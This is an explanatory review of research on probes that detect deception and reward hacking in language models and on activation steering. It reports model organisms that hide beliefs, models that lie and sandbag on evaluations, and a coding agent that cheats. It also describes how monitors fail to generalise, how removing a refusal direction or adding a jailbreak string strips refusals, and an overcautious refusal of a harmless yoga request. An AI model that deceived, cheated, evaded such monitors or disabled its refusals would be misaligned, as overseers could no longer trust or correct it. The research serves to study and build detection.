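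F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking was. If 80% of a model's replies were hacks, flagging everything would give a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.89. A bigger problem is that the training labels taught the classifiers to tell which version of the model had produced a token, so they may partly recognise other effects of the fine-tuning, such as a change in style. Recognising those effects would also make the score rise with the share of reward hacks in the data. Comparing honest and hacking replies from the same fine-tuned model would be a better test.

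In Llama, the score was highest early in the written reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first part of the reasoning would therefore work much better on Llama than on Qwen. It is also unclear whether these results would apply to the coding agent, because these models had learned to cheat from examples, while the agent found its shortcut while trying to solve a task.

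The classifiers took their input from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts each activation into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that these features correspond to recognisable concepts more closely than the raw activations do. The study did not compare the classifiers with probes trained directly on the activations, so it can't show that the features helped.

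In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested both plain probes and probes on sparse-autoencoder features for detecting deception. According to Bajwa and Poesio, plain logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts. The high-stakes probes do not use sparse autoencoders because earlier work had found them unreliable for monitoring. None of these studies shows that sparse-autoencoder features work better than plain probes as detectors.

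### Strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B

Much of the later work builds on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained their probe on activations from layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the paired honest and deceptive instructions that Bajwa and Poesio later copied. They tested it on situations less artificial than those instructions. In one test, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. A third test has 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive answer.

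The probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the role-play scenarios, while Bajwa and Poesio reached 0.706 with a much smaller model. Their best probe scored 0.992 on another test where, as in the training data, only the system prompt differed. This is consistent with the suspicion that their probe was detecting the instruction.

They think the size of the model is the most plausible reason for their lower score. Their attention probe for high-stakes conversations also scored 0.755 on one dataset, where the original scored about 0.96. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the same kind of probe averaged 0.887 across datasets on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. That difference is much smaller, so model size probably explains only part of the gap.

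Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a recall of at least 96% with a false positive rate of 1%, which would be accurate enough for many practical uses. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). They could match this figure only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code, and recall fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

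The discrepancy comes from how the code sets the threshold. The paper describes scoring each reply by the average over its tokens and choosing a threshold that 1% of harmless replies exceed, but the code used a threshold that 1% of harmless *tokens* exceed. The two thresholds can be very different when replies vary in length. Suppose that 95 harmless replies have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and five have 10 high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens make up only 0.3% of all tokens, so the code would put the threshold among the low scores and flag all five short replies, for a false positive rate of 5%. A correct threshold has to be higher, so it catches fewer lies.

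The correction doesn't affect the AUROC of 0.964. Even the corrected threshold gives little information about false alarms on honest answers in tempting situations, because it was set using harmless replies to ordinary instructions.

### New kinds of lie

In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open models. The models lie because of a prompt in some settings and because of fine-tuning in others. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of these settings.

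In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used the collection to measure how well probes generalise. They trained small neural-network probes on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training data, the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user asked whether a statement was true. With all the data and full access to the activations, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new statements. A classifier given only the text of the question and the reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model, so the activations added information.

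On three kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the average fell to 0.67. The probe did worst when a harmful request led the model to choose a different answer from its usual one, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. The smallest drop on Llama, 0.18, was in a game where the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself. The system prompts in that game can also tell the model to lie, so the probe may have been recognising those instructions.

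Training the probes on more than about 560 transcripts made them slightly worse at detecting the new kinds of lie, even as they kept improving on the original kind. Up to that point, their scores on the new kinds had held steady. A developer who tested only on the original kind would have missed the decline. The extra examples probably taught the probes more about the particular way in which the original lies arose.

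The probes don't seem to fail because they are too simple. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models from the Gemma 3 family to say whether they had just lied. These detectors had far more capacity than a probe. The researchers trained them on half of the types of lie and tested them on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the models without fine-tuning. Increasing the variety of the training data did not help.

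The detectors that did transfer worked across settings that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on one way of hiding an ability worked well on another, in which models played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned surface features of each setting, such as agreement in the sycophancy examples, rather than anything general about deceit.

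### From prompted lies to trained ones

A dangerous model might lie to protect a hidden aim it picked up during training, and its system prompt probably wouldn't have told it to lie. Researchers don't have a collection of such cases, so they build substitutes, called model organisms, by deliberately training models to misbehave.

Cooney and colleagues modified two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to make 13 models that each conceal an assumption or behaviour. Some assume the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Others invent academic citations or do badly on mathematics questions in English, but deny doing so. All 13 mention what they conceal in the chain of thought but leave it out of the answer.

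The researchers tried three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. The first is the Apollo probe, retrained for each model. The second, a probe called Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no when asked whether it has just lied. For the third, the researchers asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the statement and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate, so 0.5 is chance.

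| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold, set on ordinary instructions, was in the wrong place, so by balanced accuracy it had become almost useless. Moving the threshold could recover part of the loss, but this requires some examples of the new lies, which the developer of a model with a secret aim wouldn't have.

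Part of the drop came from the subject of the lies. Cooney and colleagues also gave models that had not been trained to lie a system prompt describing the secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe did badly on these models too. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its failure on the trained models seems to come from the training. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models' lies, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

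Lies from more capable models do not seem to be harder to detect in general. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and every detector tended to do better on the more capable models. It is unknown whether this holds for trained lies. They note that an earlier result had suggested more capable models might be harder, because Apollo-style probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025).

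The researchers produced the trained lies by having a model imitate transcripts written under a system prompt, so even these lies were not spontaneous and may still resemble instructed lies inside the model. The harmful requests in Liars' Bench come closer to testing spontaneous deception, because nobody told those models to lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho's probes performed at chance in one of those settings.

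### What do the labels mean?

These studies mostly define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite. Researchers can check whether the statement is false, but they have to infer the belief. They usually ask the model the same question in a neutral setting and treat its answer as its belief.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argued that their probe detects more than the instruction to deceive. Since both versions of each training pair share the same statement, they wrote, the difference in activations "should represent the model's 'intent' to complete the fact deceptively". The probe's good results on insider trading and role-play also make it less likely that it recognises only the wording of the training prompts. But an instruction to deceive also gives the model a different character to play, and a probe could detect that instead of the intent.

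Role-play is a problem for the test data too. A model that plays a drug company's press officer and denies a contamination scare may represent only that its character would deny it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem. As Hopkins and colleagues summarise the argument, a prompt can even change what the model believes while it plays the part. If it does, a contradiction between the model's statements in two contexts doesn't prove that it lied.

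The same argument applies to the difference between strategic deception and reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to. Similarly, a model that is unsure of an answer may agree with the user because of how the question was worded, and a researcher who sees only the changed answer will record it as a lie. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled many of their examples in roughly this way. When they had GPT-5 check the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed, including 46% of those for one form of sycophancy. They say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

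Model organisms have the same weakness. A model trained to say that the sky is green might now believe it, or might say it without any belief about the sky. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs their supposed lies contradicted. If those models weren't lying, a probe was right not to flag them.

Some tasks tested indirectly whether the models used a hidden belief about the user's gender. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. Models built on one base model used the gender they had learned in 60% of these tasks, and those built on the other did so in 78%. Scores of 100% aren't expected, because some answers don't need the belief. An earlier model organism, trained to believe that the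 user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

This kind of check can't remove the difficulty entirely. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can already detect another way. The most important lies might leave no evidence that other methods can find, and test scores could then overstate how well probes detect deception.

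How much the accuracy of the labels matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues think that current detectors are far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal" with 95% confidence. Supporting such a claim would require correct labels. An auditor who only wants to know which transcripts to read first can use a probe that detects something correlated with lying. Labels for reward hacking need not depend on what the model believes, because an auditor can check the code.

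## How does activation steering work, and what does a changed output prove?

Steering can show something that a probe's score can't, which is whether a direction in the activations affects what the model does.

### Building a steering vector

The simplest steering vector is the difference of means between examples with and without a behaviour, the same direction that can serve as a probe. Researchers add it while the model runs:

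$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation the model computed, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Later layers use $h'$ instead of $h$. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction.

The best-known steering vector controls refusal, a chat model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) built one for each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the fixed tokens between the instruction and the reply, after the model had read the whole instruction. Each combination of layer and token gave one candidate vector. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best caused refusals when added and prevented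 them when removed, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. A researcher building a probe would instead have chosen the layer where activations for harmful and harmless instructions are easiest to tell apart.

The two choices can differ because a concept can be present at a layer where steering has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which covers 24 families of simple concepts, describes layers where a nonlinear classifier can find the concept but the difference of means does not line up with the step that turns activations into output probabilities. Steering fails at those layers. The usual rule of thumb, to steer at the middle layer, does not account for these differences between concepts.

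Researchers also have to choose which tokens to steer. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at a single layer but at every token, including those in the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered only from the last token of the prompt onwards, so the model processed the earlier tokens without steering.

The same $\alpha$ can be a small push in one model and a large one in another, because activations differ in length. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set the push as a fraction of the activation's length. Their reference strength was a tenth for a Llama and a Qwen model but a hundredth for Gemma 3 12B, which has far longer activations. Bajwa and Poesio instead scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 covers the distance from the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. Large pushes tend to make the text incoherent,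 so researchers usually try several strengths and check text quality at each.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Researchers can also remove a direction, which they call directional ablation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

The vector $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and $h \cdot \hat{v}$ measures how far the activation points along it. The formula subtracts that much of $\hat{v}$ from $h$. In the earlier two-number example, removing the direction (1, 1) turns an activation of (2, 0) into (1, −1), and one of (1, 1) into (0, 0). Removal changes an activation only as much as it pointed along the direction, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount.

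Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, because later layers could otherwise have added it back. They also showed that they could get the same effect permanently by editing the model's parameters so that no layer writes along that direction.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it gives evidence on whether it is necessary. For the coding agent, researchers can test sufficiency by adding the "desperate" vector to runs in which the agent would have been honest, and necessity by removing the vector from runs in which the agent would have cheated. Adding the "calm" vector reduced cheating in Anthropic's experiments, but this is not equivalent to removing the "desperate" vector, because it introduces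 another direction and may leave the "desperate" one in place.

If the agent still cheats without the "desperate" direction, it didn't need that direction to cheat. The reason is less certain if the agent stops cheating. Removal sets the activation's component along the direction to zero, which may differ from its value in ordinary honest runs, so the unusual value itself could have changed the behaviour.

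### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested both interventions on all 13 models. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions that they would normally follow. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer after the direction was removed, and gave unsafe answers. The researchers concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

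They also found evidence that the refusal direction is involved in refusal when nobody is steering the model. Some jailbreaks are meaningless strings of characters that users append to a harmful request. The researchers tested one such string, which worked on a small Qwen model, with 128 harmful instructions. Activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the plain instructions and for the same instructions followed by random strings of the same length. With the jailbreak string, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions. The jailbreak suppressed both refusal and the refusal direction without anyone editing the activations, though this result covers only one string and one model.

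It is less clear what the direction represents. The models refused the harmful instructions, so the vector could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger", and Gemma's claim that yoga is dangerous fits that reading. A model that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one will refuse it, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two possibilities. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues separated them in 2025, finding a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing while its activations still marked the request as harmful.

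### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues described their paper as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the best direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by starting with a random vector and adjusting it step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them without changing answers to harmless requests. Adding their vector caused refusals more effectively than adding the difference-of-means vector at the same length.

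They then found cones of refusal directions. Each cone consists of several perpendicular directions and every mixture of them with positive weights, all of which control refusal.

A simple calculation shows why so many directions can work. Suppose that a model refuses whenever its activation points far enough along some direction $u$ of length 1. Adding $\alpha\hat{v}$ changes this quantity by

$$\alpha\,(u \cdot \hat{v})$$

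If $u \cdot \hat{v}$ is 0.2, then $\hat{v}$ is nearly perpendicular to $u$, yet a push along $\hat{v}$ that is five times as long has the same effect on refusal as a push along $u$. When an activation has 4,096 numbers, there is an enormous number of such directions. Removal is more selective. If an activation lies entirely along $u$, removing $\hat{v}$ shortens it along $u$ by only 0.2², or 4%. A direction can therefore seem sufficient when researchers add it, even though removing it makes almost no difference.

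Even two perpendicular directions that both pass the removal test may belong to one mechanism. If each lies at 45 degrees to $u$, removing either one halves the activation's length along $u$, which may be enough to stop the refusal. Removing one direction in an early layer can also change how much of another the later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that can each be removed without changing how much of the others is present, including in later layers, and still found several. They take this as evidence that more than one mechanism produces refusal.

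Wang and colleagues asked how many directions a researcher needs to control a model reliably. They compared two kinds of refusal. The model either declines a harmful request because of its safety training, or declines even a harmless one, such as a request to explain nuclear fission and fusion, because the prompt orders it to refuse everything. They built sets of one, two, three and five directions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and counted steering as successful only when the reply changed as intended and stayed coherent.

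Adding or removing one direction controlled safety refusals nearly as well as using five, and quite different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control general refusals. Arditi and colleagues' result is therefore supported for the refusals they studied, but "the refusal direction" is too broad a name for what they found.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for 11 types of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each type has its own direction, but adding any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. When a direction is removed, several components of refusal remain. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions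 than refusals of harmful ones, so removing one or two directions may leave much of what causes the mistaken refusals.

### What the comparison with an unsteered run can prove

Arditi and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable next token. The same prompt then gives the same reply every time, so any difference in a steered run comes from the steering. When a model samples its tokens at random, researchers need to compare many steered and unsteered runs to separate the effect of steering from chance.

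Comparing outputs with and without steering shows the effect of steering, but steering may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Suppose that two numbers in an activation are almost always equal, and a steering vector raises only one of them. Later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, so their response to it is poor evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary runs.

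Steering can also change the output by making the model incoherent. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish would have counted as not refusing. They therefore had a second model check whether the replies contained harmful content. Steering may also have disrupted the model if it has the same effect in both directions. In Walsh and Barkett's gambling experiment, the average wager rose even when they reversed the vector.

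The standard control for general disturbance is a random vector of the same length, which researchers call a norm-matched control. If random pushes change the behaviour as much as the steering vector does, there is nothing special about the steering vector. Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, though, since a model may be much more sensitive along some directions than along others. Sadeghi and Becker instead matched vectors by their side effect on unrelated text:

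$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$N$ is a set of neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The researchers compared all directions at the same value of $K$. This equalises the disturbance on neutral text, but two vectors with the same $K$ may still disturb the task by different amounts.

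An experiment on trivia questions used random vectors as a control. Three models could answer or reply "I don't know", and the steering vector pointed from questions that a model could answer towards ones that it couldn't. On questions where a model gave a wrong answer but didn't repeat it consistently when asked again, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random vectors raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the increase came from the steering vector's particular direction.

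The control also prevented the false conclusion that the vector had helped the models to retrieve facts. On questions that a model first answered wrongly but got right in at least one further attempt, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the first answers, while random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Sadeghi and Becker concluded that the answers had been nearly tied and that a small push in any direction could change them.

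A random-direction test is still fairly easy to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. The test can rule out that any direction would have the same effect, but not that many loosely related directions would. For the coding agent, a more demanding comparison would be the vector for another unpleasant emotion, scaled to have the same side effect. If that vector increased cheating just as much, "desperate" would be too specific a name for the cause.

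### Can a probe's direction steer?

The direction used by an accurate probe can fail when used for steering, as the two-number example shows. Honest runs average (0, 0) and cheating runs average (1, 1), but the best classifier has weights of (1, 0.25) because the second number is noisy. An average cheating run scores 1.25. Pushing an average honest run along the classifier's direction until it has the same score moves it to about (1.18, 0.29), rather than to the cheating average of (1, 1).

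The probe now scores the run as a typical cheating run, but the second number has moved less than a third of the way to its average in cheating runs. If the later layers rely on the second number, the model's behaviour will hardly change. Pushing until the second number reaches 1 would take the first to 4, three standard deviations above its average in cheating runs.

Multiplying each of the classifier's weights by the variance of the number it applies to gives back (1, 1), the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker state the general rule that multiplying the best classifier's weights by the covariance matrix gives a multiple of the difference of means. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) makes the related theoretical objection that a probe is a rule for scoring activations, which is mathematically a different kind of object from an activation. Adding one to the other is therefore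 not necessarily the right way to change the concept.

In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, a method for making a model's answers more truthful. As Bajwa and Poesio describe it, the method trains a logistic regression probe on each attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention step), then steers the heads whose probes are most accurate. The probes were useful for choosing which heads to steer, but the difference of means was a clearly better steering direction than the probes' own directions. Marks and Tegmark found the same when they compared the two directions for truth.

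Sadeghi and Becker went further by testing a range of directions between the two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the best classifier, and with a very large $\lambda$ it gives the difference of means. In the two-number example, a $\lambda$ of 2.5 gives a direction of about (1, 0.54), and a $\lambda$ of 25 gives (1, 0.90).

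They measured detection and steering along this range in three models, for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. Detection was best when $\lambda$ roughly equalled the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was strongest when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which is much closer to the difference of means. This gap between the best values of $\lambda$ for detection and steering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

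The choice of direction mattered more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the direction that detected the concept best steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, and a direction between them had 27% to 56% more. Much of that advantage came from building the vectors on one kind of text and steering on another. When the researchers matched the texts, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

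They also translated directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. The difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. Some of that loss may come from the map.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy in one model

Earlier comparisons used different models, behaviours and measures, so the gap between detecting and steering might have come from those differences. Bajwa and Poesio tested both detection and steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using one procedure for three behaviours. They took steering directions from the difference of means and logistic regression, both fitted to activations averaged over tokens, and from an attention probe. They applied these directions to a block of five neighbouring layers at strengths from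 −2 to 2.

Their main measure comes from Marks and Tegmark. The model reads a transcript without the behaviour and answers whether the behaviour is present, while the researchers steer only the transcript's tokens. If $D$ is the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the score is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D^-_{\text{steered}} - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

The minus sign marks transcripts without the behaviour, and the plus sign marks transcripts with it. This normalised indirect effect is 0 if steering does nothing, 1 if it makes the model answer as it normally does for transcripts with the behaviour, and above 1 if it moves the answer further than that. The table gives the score at strength 2 and the best detector for the same data.

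| Behaviour and test data | Best detector (AUROC) | Steering: difference of means | Steering: attention probe | Steering: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, as in training | Three probes tied (1.000) | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Deception, same answer under two system prompts | Difference of means, averaged (0.992) | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Deception, role-play | Logistic regression, averaged (0.706) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
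| High stakes, as in training | Attention probe (0.996) | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression, averaged (0.774) | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Sycophancy, as in training | Difference of means, last token (0.976) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | 0.40 | 0.77 | Within 0.07 of zero |

The results for deception and high stakes mostly fit the earlier pattern. Logistic regression was the best detector on both role-play and real conversations, but its direction was the weakest for steering, and the difference of means was the strongest. For sycophancy, the difference of means was instead the best detector, and the attention probe's direction was the best for steering.

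Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their data caused part of the reversal. Averaging over a whole reply dilutes the answer word, which the attention probe had learned to weight more heavily. The researchers also never steered with the best detector, a difference of means fitted to the last token alone. The result is therefore weak evidence that logistic regression finds better steering directions for sycophancy.

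They also tested whether steering changed the model's behaviour by having it write new replies while steered. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence, with 24 replies per setting. On high-stakes prompts like those in the training data, the difference-of-means vector raised the average behaviour score from 4.08 to 7.54 at strength 2 and lowered it to 2.46 at strength −2. On real conversations, the same vector raised the score only from 1.67 to 2.38, although it had moved the model's yes-or-no answers by more than the whole gap. For deception, no vector moved the behaviour score by more than about 1.4 points. Steering can evidently change how a model classifies a transcript without making the model behave that way.

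For sycophancy, the two measures gave opposite results. On arithmetic questions, steering with the difference of means at strength 1 raised judged sycophancy from 1.04 to 9.42, while the yes-or-no measure fell to −0.92. Coherence dropped from 8.17 to 4.17, so the judge was scoring rather broken text. At strength 2, the replies received the lowest possible coherence score and no longer counted as sycophantic. The attention probe's direction was the best by the yes-or-no measure but hardly changed judged sycophancy. The reversal therefore depends on the measure as well as on the data.

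The experiment had no random-direction control, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller effects came from general disturbance. On role-play, the difference-of-means direction raised the deception measure at strengths of both −2 and 2, and the logistic regression direction raised it most at −2. The researchers chose their steering layers by testing the difference of means, which gave that method a slight advantage. They also did not check the judge's scores against human scores. Every transcript they steered started without the behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether any of these directions would suppress a behaviour already present.

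Steering also had its strongest effects on high stakes and sycophancy at layers 6 to 10, well before the layers where they were easiest to detect (20 and 19, respectively). A plausible reason is that probes work best after the model has combined the relevant information, by which point too few layers remain for steering to have its full effect. For deception, the best layer for detection (12) fell within the best range for steering (11 to 15).

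### Steering towards correct reasoning

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would make a model reason better. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle, so testing many vectors took little compute. The model receives six numbers and a target, combines the numbers with arithmetic, and goes back a step when it gets stuck. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. At every step, the researchers could calculate whether the target could still be reached.

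Linear probes could predict from the activations whether the model's final answer would be right. Their AUROC was above chance early in the reasoning and rose to about 0.94 by the end. By then, however, the model had often written out the solution, so there was less left to predict.

The researchers steered with probe directions, differences of means, and vectors optimised to make correct final answers more probable. They varied the layer, the component of the model, the token position and the strength, but no vector reliably improved the results. They also varied the number of attention heads steered in tests on 256 problems, and no setting corrected more than five wrong answers. One difference of means corrected five and spoiled four that had been right, one optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and a probe direction applied to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven.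 Steering at more points in the reasoning changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

Tests of this size could miss a small improvement, and a tiny model trained on one puzzle may not resemble a large one. But the optimised vectors failed too, so the problem wasn't just a poor choice between the probe and the difference of means. The vectors did change the length of the model's reasoning and how often it went back a step.

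Correctness may be the wrong kind of property to steer. The same vector is used for every problem, so it can't contain the information that 10 × 50 is the right next step in this one. At best, it could change how the model searches for an answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier studies that improved accuracy this way, by steering how often a model reflects on its work or switches to another approach.

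## How reliably does steering control behaviour?

A developer can change a model's behaviour by prompting it or training it further. Steering has some practical advantages over both because it needs little data, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and lets the developer adjust its strength while the model runs. These advantages matter much less if a sentence in the prompt controls the model better.

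### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, steering and further training on 500 concepts, using versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), for relating to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades:

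$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent essay on the bridge that ignores the instruction scores 0. An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, chose the best one and scored it on five other instructions. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept.

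The steering scores in the table are averages over the two layers tested in each model. The last column gives the same methods' average AUROC for detecting the concepts in text.

| Method | What it does | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks for the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Learns an edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | Not tested |
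| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra parameters | 0.64 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | Adds the average difference | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of one feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | Adds the probe's weights | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, presumably because that model follows instructions better, while most of the steering methods hardly improved or got worse. *AxBench* counts LoReFT as further training, although it acts on activations, so the gap between steering and training depends partly on how one classifies such methods. Learning from example answers didn't guarantee success, as a plain vector trained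 to make such answers more probable had the lowest average score, 0.03.

The prompting result seems solid. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated it on the 9B model and got 1.079. But *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that the test favours prompting, because developers train chat models to do what a prompt asks. Nothing in that training would discourage a model from mentioning a bridge. Safety researchers, however, mostly want to control behaviour that a model might not change when asked, such as deception.

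### Attempts to close the gap

Sparse autoencoders did badly partly because *AxBench* used automatic labels to match features to concepts. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the score. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Their features steered almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. However, their procedure discarded features with little effect on the output and kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, so they tested concepts that suited the method.

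Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed how the vector is learned. They trained it on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, so that adding the vector made the first answer more probable and removing its direction from the activations made the second more probable. On Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, this method narrowed the gap between steering and prompting but did not close it. Steering had a clearer advantage in keeping a concept out of the answers. Jailbreaks that got a model to ignore a written prohibition often failed against steering.

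In April 2026 Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, proposed letting the strength depend on the activation:

$$h' = h + (c \cdot h + b)\,v$$

The direction $v$ stays fixed, while the vector $c$ and the constant $b$ determine how strongly to steer at each token. The researchers learned $c$ and $b$ separately for every layer, from only ten example answers per task. They tested the method on 11 tasks and four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 65.1% for the same directions at a fixed strength. The improvement was largest on complex tasks. Averaged over the four models, the score for step-by-step mathematics rose from 42% to 76%, while the score for making text more positive hardly changed.

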